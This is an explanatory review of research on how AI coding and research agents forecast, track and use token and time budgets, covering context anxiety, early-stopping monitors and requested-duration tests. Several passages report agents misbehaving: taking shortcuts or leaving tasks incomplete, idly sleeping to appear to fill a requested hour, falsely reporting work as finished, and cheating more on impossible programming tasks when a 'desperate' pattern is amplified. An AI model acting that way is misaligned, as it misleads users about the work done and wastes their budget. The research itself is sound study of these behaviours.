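A forecast made before the run starts would be even more useful, since the user could decide whether to start. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast their token use on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent could explore the code and run existing tests, but instead of making the repair, it had to estimate how many tokens it would need. The researchers compared the estimates with the average token use over four real runs of each task.

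The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. All eight models guessed too low, especially for input tokens, where their forecasts varied little while actual use rose into the millions. The prompt's worked example, which estimated about 1.27 million tokens, might have anchored the answers. But when Bai and colleagues removed it for two of the models, the forecasts fell even further short and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21.

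Agents' forecasts of their token use are too low partly because the harness resends the whole conversation at every call, so the user pays each time for everything the agent has already read. In the formula from *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), if one part of a run adds g tokens to the conversation and n calls follow, those calls take n · g extra input tokens. Opening a 5,000-token file with 40 calls to go therefore adds 200,000 tokens to the final total. A forecast based on how hard the bug is can easily leave this out. Resending can't be the whole explanation, because *BAGEN* left the repeated history out of its token counts on coding tasks and the forecasts were still too low.

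Token use varies between runs of the same task, which also limits how accurate an early forecast can be. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same task four times, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Experts' estimates of how long a task would take were also weak predictors of token use: 6.7% of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

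Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting the cost of a task as on doing it. For Sonnet 4.5, the prediction cost about a third as much as the task, and for GPT-5.2 less than 6% as much. At those lower costs, a forecast could be used to flag tasks that are likely to be expensive, though it is too noisy to set a cap for any one of them.

Models' forecasts improve somewhat once a run is under way, but they are still overconfident. Ouyang and colleagues asked models for ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time. On 48 repeatedly run tasks, the ranges contained it 52.7% of the time at the start and 77.0% during the run. A small statistical predictor trained on records of earlier runs reached 82.0% and 91.2%, partly because its ranges were about twice as wide at the start and 1.6 times as wide later. In wider tests on four sets of tasks and six models,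 the predictor's typical error was slightly larger than that of the best alternative at the start, but 28% smaller during a run. The predictor makes no calls to a language model and takes about 33 milliseconds per run, so a harness could update the forecast after every call.

### Would a working agent judge any better?

*BAGEN* collected its forecasts after the runs had been recorded, so they could not affect what the agents did. This is true whether the runs had no budget, as the main text states, or had token caps, as the appendix indicates. An agent that declared its task impossible while still working on it might try a shorter route.

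Warehouse least resembles a real deadline. Lin and colleagues recorded each run before setting a cash target and limits on time, space and spending, which they chose so that half of the runs met all the conditions. A verdict of "impossible" counted as correct if the recorded run had missed the target, even though the agent never knew about the target and might have reached it if it had tried.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) came closest to testing this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, by questioning agents during the run. Ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified with a budget of 70 tool calls. After each call, the model estimated its probability of succeeding within the budget. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly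 on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. As a result, their estimates distinguished the two groups less well late in the run than at the first step.

Replaying the runs is therefore unlikely to have caused the optimism in *BAGEN*. But 70 calls were nearly always enough, so the agents in this experiment misjudged their ability to solve the task more than the number of calls it would take. The experiment did not test how agents forecast when a tight cap could stop them from finishing.

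Token use on failed tasks also suggests that agents cannot tell when they will not finish. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight of their models solved with 100 that all eight failed. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks they failed, whereas an agent that recognized a hopeless task would have stopped sooner. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi K2.

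A second copy of the model can be more skeptical without being better at telling success from failure. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a second copy review a coding agent's work at three points in each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. The table gives the average estimated chance of success.

| Model | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% | Actual success |
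|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Average confidence fell toward the actual success rate, and Claude's fell below it. But confidence fell by about the same amount whether the run eventually succeeded or failed. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A harness that stopped runs when the reviewer lost confidence would therefore have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

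### What training improved

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make forecasts for an easier version of Sokoban with one box. They tested it on 380 points in recorded runs, half of which led to success within the budget. Before training, its verdicts were right 25.5% of the time, which is worse than giving the same verdict every time. After it was trained to imitate 794 worked examples, its verdicts were right about 90% of the time.

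The researchers conclude that the model already had this ability and needed only to learn the form of the answer. But the examples could also have taught it a rule of thumb for this one puzzle, such as that long runs fail. Two results support this second explanation. Models trained on either Sokoban or Search-R1 and then tested on the other kept only 17% to 36% of their score on the task they had trained on. And when the researchers trained the same small model on SWE-bench forecasts, its verdicts were right only 28.9% of the time and none of its ranges contained the true cost.

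Training improved the ranges less than the verdicts. Before training, 10.5% of the Sokoban ranges contained the true token count. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices and receives a reward for good forecasts, raised this to 47%, and the midpoint of the typical range was off by 28%. A version that had learned to give ranges of 1,000 tokens either side contained the true count about 90% of the time or more, but the midpoint of its typical range was off by about 170%. With reinforcement learning but no examples to imitate, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

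### Stopping on an "impossible" verdict

A harness could end a run the first time the model answers "impossible". Lin and colleagues applied this rule to their recordings and report that it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | Reported false-alarm rate | False alarms that came from Warehouse |
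|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% | 176 of 183 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% | 69 of 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% | 61 of 63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% | 189 of 190 |

The rule saved many tokens despite the late alarms, partly because it ends a run at the first alarm. Even a model that answers "feasible" nine times out of ten is stopped at its first exception, which can come early. Warehouse also raised the average, with savings of 42% to 91% of the tokens. The rule saved 11% to 48% on Sokoban. On Search-R1, where most runs ended within two or three turns, it saved less than 4% for four of the five models.

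The false-alarm rates are probably too low. The paper defines them as the share of forecasts on successful runs that were wrongly "impossible", but the totals are too large to cover only successful runs. GPT-5.2's Warehouse rate of 13.8%, for example, is 176 false alarms out of 1,279 forecasts. That is about ten forecasts for each of the 128 runs, half of which failed. Over the successful half alone, the rate would be nearly 28%. A run ends at its first false alarm, so the share of successful runs lost matters more than the share of forecasts. At about ten forecasts per run, the 176 false alarms must have affected at least a quarter of the 64 successful runs.

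Coding looks more promising. None of the five models raised a false alarm on SWE-bench, and the savings on failed runs ranged from 7% for Qwen to 51% for Gemini. But the sample is small. Opus had 46 successful runs, and losing none of them is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 6%.

### The price of checking

These savings exclude the cost of the forecasts, which require the model to reread the conversation at every turn. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) count the cost of checking. They also object in principle to judging runs by whether they will stay within budget, because this can end an expensive run that would eventually have passed. Their monitor instead predicts whether the finished work will pass its tests, regardless of cost.

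The condition for saving money is simple. Let C be the cost of letting every run finish, A the cost that stopping avoids, M the cost of the checks and f the share of successful runs that the rule stops by mistake. The cost per solved task falls only if

A − M > f · C.

If the rule kills 5% of the successes, it has to cut total spending by more than 5% after paying for the checks.

Using general-purpose models to predict failure on SWE-bench Verified raised the cost per solved task. Liang and colleagues tested six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. At regular intervals, each model read the latest three steps of a run and estimated the chance of failure. The cost increase ranged from 8% to 117%. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, but its checks cost $127 and raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

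The monitor in *StopLoss* is a group of five small models trained on the recorded outcomes of earlier runs, and each check costs a fortieth of a cent. On runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successes, but it caught only 5% of the failures. On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it caught none. On part of SWE-bench Pro, it cut Luna's cost per solved task by 24% and total spending by about 45%. But it also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded, so the savings are worthwhile only for someone who has more tasks than they can afford to run.

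### A hard task or a failing attempt

An agent may be predicted to fail because the task is hard or because this attempt is going badly, and only the second is a reason to start again. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, separated the two using 147,002 recorded coding runs, including many repeated attempts at the same task. They trained several predictors on the early part of each run, from simple counts of the agent's actions to a small language model. After 20,000 tokens, the predictors had some success in telling hard tasks from easy ones. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, they were no better than chance at picking the successful one.

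The researchers then simulated runs under a shared cap, such as 75,000 tokens, and compared three policies: continue, restart when the predictor predicts failure, or restart equally often at random. Restarting based on the predictor beat random restarts by up to two percentage points, almost entirely because it avoided restarting easy tasks. Continuing solved more tasks than either restart policy, at a lower average cost, in 216 of the 224 settings. A restart discards everything the agent has learned about the code and leaves the new attempt with a smaller budget than the first.

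Srinivasan and colleagues did not test agents' own judgments of whether they would finish, and an agent has more evidence for such a judgment late in a run. But *BAGEN* did not compare attempts at the same task, so its early alarms may also reflect how hard the task is. If so, a harness could screen out hopeless tasks before spending anything on them.

Stopping works better if the next attempt can build on the last. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) pairs a small failure monitor with a retry that keeps the agent's edits to the code. Srinivasan and colleagues report that, with the monitor set to tolerate many false alarms, this raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.6-27B solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%.

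## Why do some agents rush when they think the end is near?

In September 2025, the software company Cognition reported that Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was almost full, even when plenty of room remained. Cognition noticed this while rebuilding its coding agent, Devin, around the model. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) calls the behavior "context anxiety", a term that doesn't imply the model has feelings.

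### What Cognition saw and changed

As its context window filled, Sonnet 4.5 summarized its progress unprompted and became more decisive about finishing the task. These habits are sensible just before a hard cap, and the Budget Tracker instructions call for something similar when less than 10% of the budget is left, but Sonnet 4.5 adopted them too soon.

The model also ran many tool calls at once early in a session but became more cautious near the limit. It wrote files such as SUMMARY.md for its own later use, especially near the end of the context window, and sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem. These notes could leave out important details of the task, and performance fell when Cognition relied on them instead of its own memory system.

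Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. This is puzzling, because Anthropic sends the model an exact count after every tool call, in the form "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". An outdated count can't be the reason, because the agent would have used more tokens since then and its estimate would be too high. Cognition didn't publish the estimates or an explanation.

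Cognition first tried to override the behavior with forceful prompts. Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough, so it had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It got better results by switching on a context window of one million tokens, which Anthropic offered as a test feature at the time, but letting the agent use only 200,000. The model then behaved normally.

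According to Anthropic's documentation, the token total given to the model matches the context window available to the request. If that was true of the larger window, an agent that had used 150,000 tokens would have been told that 850,000 remained, although Cognition would allow it only 50,000 more. Because the real limit had not changed and the history could grow just as long, the improvement suggests that the agent had been reacting to the window it was told about. However, Cognition gives no success rates for either setting. An agent given the wrong total also gets no warning of the real limit, so its harness has to save or compress the work in time.

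### Compaction and context resets

When a task is too long for one window, a harness can use compaction:

1. As the conversation nears the limit, a model summarizes the older part.
2. The harness replaces that part with the summary.
3. The same agent continues the task with a shorter history.

A context reset replaces the agent's whole conversation:

1. The agent writes a handoff that records the state of the work and the next steps.
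2. The harness clears the context window completely.
3. A fresh agent starts from the handoff and continues the work.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling the fresh agent exactly how to begin. For a coding task, the agent should read the progress notes, the list of tests and the version history, then check that the basic functions work before adding anything.

Anthropic saw the same behavior in its harness for building software over many sessions. In Sonnet 4.5, the behavior was strong enough that compaction alone did not give good results on long tasks, so the harness needed resets. Anthropic attributes this to compaction preserving continuity, which means the agent doesn't start fresh.

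The mechanism is therefore unclear, since compaction does free up space. The agent may approach the limit again before each new compaction, or it may infer from the summary that it is far into a long session. Anthropic's harness had the agent build one feature at a time and reset between sessions, so the agent may seldom have come near the limit.

Resets use extra tokens and time on every run and complicate the harness. They also depend on the handoff. If it omits a decision or constraint, the next agent can't look it up because the old conversation is no longer in its window. Cognition's experience with incomplete notes shows that this risk is real.

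### What changed in later models

Claude Opus 4.5, the next model Anthropic tried, did not seem to need resets. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that, with the same harness, the rushing was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic's post on harness design reports only that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the rushing. It describes how an engineer dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Claude Opus 4.6, an agent run this way worked coherently for more than two hours while building a music program.

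Anthropic presents this as an improvement in the model, but the two models may also have received different information. Unlike some other models, Opus 4.5 does not currently receive a count of its remaining tokens. If it didn't receive one when Anthropic made the comparison either, it may have stopped rushing because it had no countdown to react to.

The behavior of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, gives some support to this second explanation. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model occasionally responds to a very long session by suggesting a new one, offering a summary for a handoff, or cutting back its work. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count where they can, or otherwise to tell the model that it has plenty of context left and should continue.

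| Model | Does Anthropic's platform send a count? | Reported behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Wraps up early, often enough to need resets |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | Early wrapping-up "largely removed" or "gone" |
| Claude Fable 5 | No, but a harness can show one | Rarely offers to hand off or trims its work |

The advice to hide the count seems to contradict the Budget Tracker results, where agents did better when they could see it. The explanation may be what happens when the count reaches zero. The tracker counted down to a hard cap, after which the agent could make no more calls. In a harness with compaction, the agent carries on after the window fills, so a countdown to that point gives the false impression that the work must end there. The sample prompt in Anthropic's general guide corrects that impression by telling the agent that the harness will compact the window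 automatically and that it should not stop early because of its token budget. Under a hard cap, the same message would mislead the agent into expecting to continue past the limit.

Early stopping still occurs in the newest models, but much of it may have other causes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model sometimes announces its next step without taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. The suggested remedy is mostly about working without supervision, though one sentence tells the model not to stop because the context or session is long. The general guide also lists finishing long tasks as a point to watch with Claude Fable 5.2, and early stopping in long agent prompts as one with Claude Haiku 5.5. None of these guides gives a rate. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's Alberti speaks favorably of Fable 5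 and names how long it can work unaided as the biggest change the team noticed.

### Evidence from models that saw no countdown

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic study of context anxiety. Six models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. They had to write out every move in a single reply, without tools. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take at least 4,095. Another model then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write.

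Such statements accompanied 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Sonnet 4.5's low rate is surprising because the problem became known through that model. Reluctance to write out thousands of moves may be a different behavior from ending an agent's task early. The setting also lacked tool calls, so Sonnet 4.5 did not get the running count it receives in an agent loop.

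The low percentages may not mean much in any case. When human annotators checked 50 of the reasoning traces, the automatic detector had flagged 21% of those that the humans considered free of such statements. And on the largest puzzles the Claude models may have been right. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate 25 tokens per move for Claude, so 12 disks would need about 102,000 tokens, and the limit on a reply was 64,000. (They also report that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these puzzles, so the estimate may be too high.)

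For a given model and number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such a statement. This doesn't show that the worry caused the failure, because a model whose attempt is already going badly may be more likely to look for a reason to give up. Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that the models give up because they overestimate how long the answer will be. Models that had expressed the worry did overestimate it by 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the models had finished, when giving up had already affected what the models wrote.

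The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct reasoning that did not express this worry, using puzzles with even numbers of disks, and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers. With seven disks, the share of replies expressing the worry fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so most of the replies that had expressed it were evidently not close to a solution. With five disks, the same training raised accuracy from 77% to 83%, while training on all correct reasoning, including examples that expressed the worry, lowered it to 47%. The examples a model learns from can therefore greatly affect whether it persists.

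A long history can also make models reason less, even when nothing suggests that a limit is near. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or after another task in the conversation. On Olympiad mathematics problems, the Shakespeare text cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning from 28,771 tokens to 16,415 and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. The largest reduction in reasoning was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview answering a science question after another task, but its accuracy barely changed.

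To isolate the effect of the added text, Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly complete reasoning by Qwen3-32B, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write that part again. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases when the problem stood alone and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem. The added text also made words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a second check, rarer. In an agent, the same effect could look like rushing near the limit, because the history is longest then. But it doesn't easily explain why Cognition's larger window helped, since the larger window left the history just as long.

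### Where the habit might come from

Training on runs that end at a limit could teach a model to hurry. If an unfinished run gets no reward, the model does better by answering while it still has room. Anthropic has not published whether it trained Sonnet 4.5 this way, but *Budget Internalization* shows that training under a tight limit can teach a habit that persists when the limit is raised. The small model trained under a 4,000-token cap still made little use of much larger caps.

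Cognition suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to store its progress outside the context window, because it kept writing notes that nobody had requested. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic announced a file-based memory tool together with Sonnet 4.5's ability to track its remaining tokens. An agent that expects to continue from its notes in a later session has less reason to finish in the current one, which would also fit Fable 5's offers to hand off work. But this explanation is inferred from behavior, and it accounts for the summaries better than it does for the shortcuts.

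A model may also imitate people, who hurry before deadlines in much of the writing it learned from. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) offers some evidence from Sonnet 4.5's internal activity. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and identified the pattern of activity that went with each. Deep into a coding session, the "desperate" pattern became active when the model detected how fast it was using up its token budget. The Transmitter quotes the model's reasoning at that point as "I need to be efficient."

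These patterns come from the initial training on mostly human text, though later training affects when they become active. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated more often on programming tasks with impossible requirements. They did not strengthen or weaken it near a token limit, which would have tested the explanation directly. Imitation also can't fully explain the habit if Opus 4.5, which presumably learned from much the same human writing, really did lose it.

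### What a controlled test would vary

Cognition and Anthropic changed models, prompts and settings while building products, and published no controlled comparison. In an ordinary run, the history grows as the real and displayed remainders shrink, so their effects are hard to separate. A test could start many copies of an agent from the same point in the same task and vary each independently:

| What varies | Possible settings | What it would test |
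|---|---|---|
| Displayed remainder | No count, 20,000 or 200,000 tokens | Whether the agent reacts to the number |
| Length of history | 50,000 or 150,000 tokens | Whether a long session is enough to cause rushing |
| True remainder | 20,000 or 200,000 tokens | Whether wrapping up early helps or wastes usable budget |

An experimenter could lengthen the history with old tool results unrelated to the remaining work. Agents that aren't shown a count should receive neutral text of the same length, as in Nabi and colleagues' placebo test. The budget actually left shouldn't affect an agent's decisions unless the harness displays it or the run reaches the limit. But it does determine whether finishing early was a mistake, because with 20,000 tokens left, a quick fix may be the best available result.

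The test should also vary what the agent is told will happen at the limit, because an agent that expects compaction has no reason to wrap up. Sonnet 4.5 would be awkward to test because Anthropic has retired it from its own platforms and its automatic count could contradict the displayed one. A later model with a million-token window and no automatic count would let the researchers set all these conditions.

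## Do agents use the budget they are given?

Agents often stop long before their limit, even when it is too far away to make them rush. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports on two benchmarks where agents work for hours, submitting repeated attempts and seeing a score for each. On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent decided to stop. On FrontierSWE, 77% of the public runs ended before the deadline. Runs on both benchmarks used about 60–65% of the available time.

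Other agents run out of time. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, 79% of the unsolved runs hit the time limit, and the agent stopped too soon in only 19%. Stopping early can be sensible, since an agent that stops once it has finished saves its user time and money. An unused budget is a fault only if the user wanted the agent to continue, or if more work would have improved the result enough to justify its cost.

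### A request to work for a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents work for as long as a user asks. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to software projects and AI research, and removed the benchmarks' own time limits. They then asked agents to work on each task for a set time, such as "a full" 20 minutes, and to do it as well as possible in that time. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, with a different requested duration each time. The three durations usually increased by a factor of four (for example, 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes), and the longest for any task was 60 hours.

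Each agent was supposed to use all of the requested time, whereas an ordinary advisory budget only sets a maximum. Every agent could check a clock. Nothing happened when the time was up, and an agent that finished early ended its run. The only enforced limit was a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest requested duration, which 41 of the 1,991 runs reached.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko counted a run as on time if it lasted between 0.95 and 1.05 times the requested duration. They also calculated the typical factor by which runs missed the request. For a 10-minute request, runs of 5 and 20 minutes are both off by a factor of two. Their third measure, the slope, is the exponent b when running time on a given task grows in proportion to the request raised to the power b. The slope is 1 for an agent that follows requests perfectly and 0 for one that ignores them.

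| | Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | GPT-6 Astra (Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical deviation | 2.86× | 1.77× | 1.18× |
| Slope within a task | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Increase in running time when the request is 16 times longer | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on a task's shortest request, where the 5% margin is tight (less than four seconds on a 75-second request). Fable missed by more, and in both directions. It overran 79% of the shortest requests, taking a median of 1.8 times as long as requested, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, after a median of 0.3 times the requested time. If the shortest requests had been hard caps, most of Fable's runs on them would have been cut off, although an agent that knew about the cap might have paced itself differently.

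Fable's running time followed the requested time more closely when a task had no natural end. On five benchmarks of open-ended work, such as improving an optimization program or reproducing a research paper, its slope was 0.77, which means that a request 16 times longer made it run about 8.5 times as long. On the other 13 benchmarks, the slope was 0.16, and the same increase made it run about 1.6 times as long. Fable still stopped early on one open-ended optimization problem, after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

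### The model or the harness

Fable ran in Anthropic's harness and the other two models in OpenAI's, so the harness could have caused the difference. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier post from the same project, reported that running time depended on the harness. Claude Code continued until it considered the problem solved, while Codex often stopped at a certain time.

To test whether the model or the harness caused the difference, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses, running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 tasks. Astra's slope was higher than Fable's by 0.71 in Claude Code and by 0.69 in Codex, while changing the harness moved either model's slope by about 0.15. Most of the difference in slope therefore comes from the model. The harness may still affect timing, because Astra finished 61% of these runs on time in Codex and 27% in Claude Code. However,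 the swapped runs also went through a different provider, which could explain part of that drop.

The transcripts show one way that Fable loses track of time. On hard questions, it tended to start counting only when it first checked the clock, after it had already been thinking. In Codex, when asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

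### Waiting out the clock

An agent that finishes on time may have stopped working before the deadline. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko were able to classify 158 Astra transcripts. In 14 of them, the agent explicitly slept after it appeared to have finished. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

Sleeping was more common in the runs that appeared to follow the time limit best, those that ended on time. Excluding question-and-answer tasks, the researchers reviewed 49 such runs by Astra. The agent slept in 14, rechecked its work in 24 and was still making progress in only 11. They counted a run as making progress if the result changed in its last fifth or if a job the task needed was still running. All four of Fable's on-time runs on these tasks met that standard. Sol slept in 3 of its 13.

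Sleeping when it had nothing left that it considered worth doing let the agent follow the instruction literally, since the run lasted the hour the user asked for. But the user waits an extra 50 minutes for a result that was ready after ten, and may believe that the agent worked on it for the full hour. Stopping after ten minutes and explaining why would be more useful if the work is really finished, but agents that stop early sometimes wrongly report that it is.

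### Whether longer work raised scores

The longest duration requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest. Between the two, scores stayed the same on 62% to 64% of tasks, depending on the model, and rose on only 23% to 25%. Astra worked about 12 times as long when given the longest duration, and its score rose on 23% of tasks but fell on about 13%. Each agent made only one attempt at each duration, so scores could also change by chance. The declines suggest that some of the improvements were luck.

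The choice of tasks partly explains this result. Nearly a quarter of them were multiple-choice questions, where extra time can't improve an answer that is already right, and Astra correctly answered 96% of the questions in one of the two sets. Stopping early lowers the score more when a task gives credit in stages. On one desktop computing task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

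ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives a better picture of the gains from long work. It followed five models for 12 hours on 134 tasks and found that the average score after t hours closely fits the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the score that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values are 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93. They imply that a second hour adds about 8 percentage points, while going from six hours to twelve adds about 3. GLM 5.1 improves more slowly and gains between 4 and 5 points from either doubling. These are averages, so many individual tasks may have nothing left to gain even while the curve is rising.

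*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, compares agents under real time limits. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used almost all the available time under every limit, while the two Claude models stopped on their own. With four hours to design an aircraft, Opus often stopped after about one. Splitting the time between two shorter runs did not beat one longer run on any task. But some agents kept working past their best aircraft design and submitted a worse one, so using the whole budget can lower the score.

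### Ten hours, then six days

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model to do well on a particular test. Most stopped well before the limit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. Some models could have improved their results by working longer. When the researchers varied the limit, the average score of GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept rising up to ten hours, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 leveled off at about five. They also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped within ten hours.

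The PostTrainBench leaderboard later added "Reprompted" entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In these runs, someone told the agent to continue whenever it stopped before the ten hours were up. These scores show what the models can do with the full budget, but users who leave the agent alone shouldn't expect the same results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on much larger projects. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw harness, the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling a language model's personality traits and the other about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables has become unreliable. For each question, the agent had six days to write a paper, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for experiments. It could check its spending and the time left at any point,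 and the researchers encouraged it to use what remained.

Both agents spent less than half of the $3,000. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. The researchers who wrote the original papers then rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The last seven hours probably mattered less than what the agents decided on the first day. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it turned to a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

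Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the outcome, because the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to the reasoning. The runs offer a little evidence for this. By the original five-day deadline, the agents had submitted drafts and lists of what they would do with more time. The researchers then gave them another day, which the agent working on personality traits used for a nine-hour test of a new method. The test failed.

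Making an agent continue did not solve the problem either. The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and the harness restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. The agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, leaving little for testing the best one at scale and only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. All three papers, including those by the two earlier agents that left money unspent, rested on experiments that were too small.

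### How long agents think work takes

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents stop early because they were trained on human writing and underestimate how much more they can do in a few hours than a person can. An agent with seven hours left might decide that there is no time for another round of revisions.

The forecasts that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected partly support this. They asked the three models how long each of the 222 tasks would take, then timed separate runs with no requested duration. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Depending on the model, between 63% and 83% of forecasts were too high.

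In *BAGEN* and the coding studies, by contrast, models forecast too few tokens. A model could make both errors at once, overestimating the minutes because it draws on how long people take and underestimating the tokens because it overlooks how often the harness resends the conversation. The studies used different models and tasks, though, so this explanation is a guess.

The idea fits Opus 4.8, the model in the two research projects, less well. In a preliminary study, it forecast an average of 99 minutes for rebuilding a program and took an average of 85, so it did not greatly overestimate how long its work takes in general. But it gave much the same forecast for short and long tasks, so it could still misjudge how long a particular experiment would take.

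An agent can keep to a requested time even if it forecasts times poorly. Astra's forecasts were off by a typical factor of 2.9, but its running times were off by 1.18 because it could check the clock during a run. Agents also rely on such cues to estimate how long a finished run took. Sol's estimates were off by a typical factor of 1.07 when the transcript was intact. When the researchers removed timestamps and other signs of time, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions, and without those the factors were between 1.4 and 2.0. An agent that has to fill a given period therefore needs to see a clock or timestamps.

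### When stopping early is right

Suppose the agent's best result so far has score B, and another stretch of work would cost c and produce a result with score X. If the agent keeps the better of the two, and each point is worth v to the user, continuing pays when

v · E[max(X − B, 0)] > c,

where E stands for the expected value. Once an agent has correctly answered a multiple-choice question, the left side is zero and it should stop. If the user has already paid for the machine until morning, c is close to zero and even a small chance of improvement is worth taking. This assumes that the agent saves its best version. If it submits whatever it made last, as some agents did with their aircraft designs, more work can make the result worse.

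By this standard, the research agents stopped too soon. They had evidence that their papers fell short, and they still had most of their money, so even an attempt that was unlikely to succeed was worth making. A search agent that gives a wrong answer with most of its tool calls unused has also stopped too soon if it had any reason to doubt the answer.

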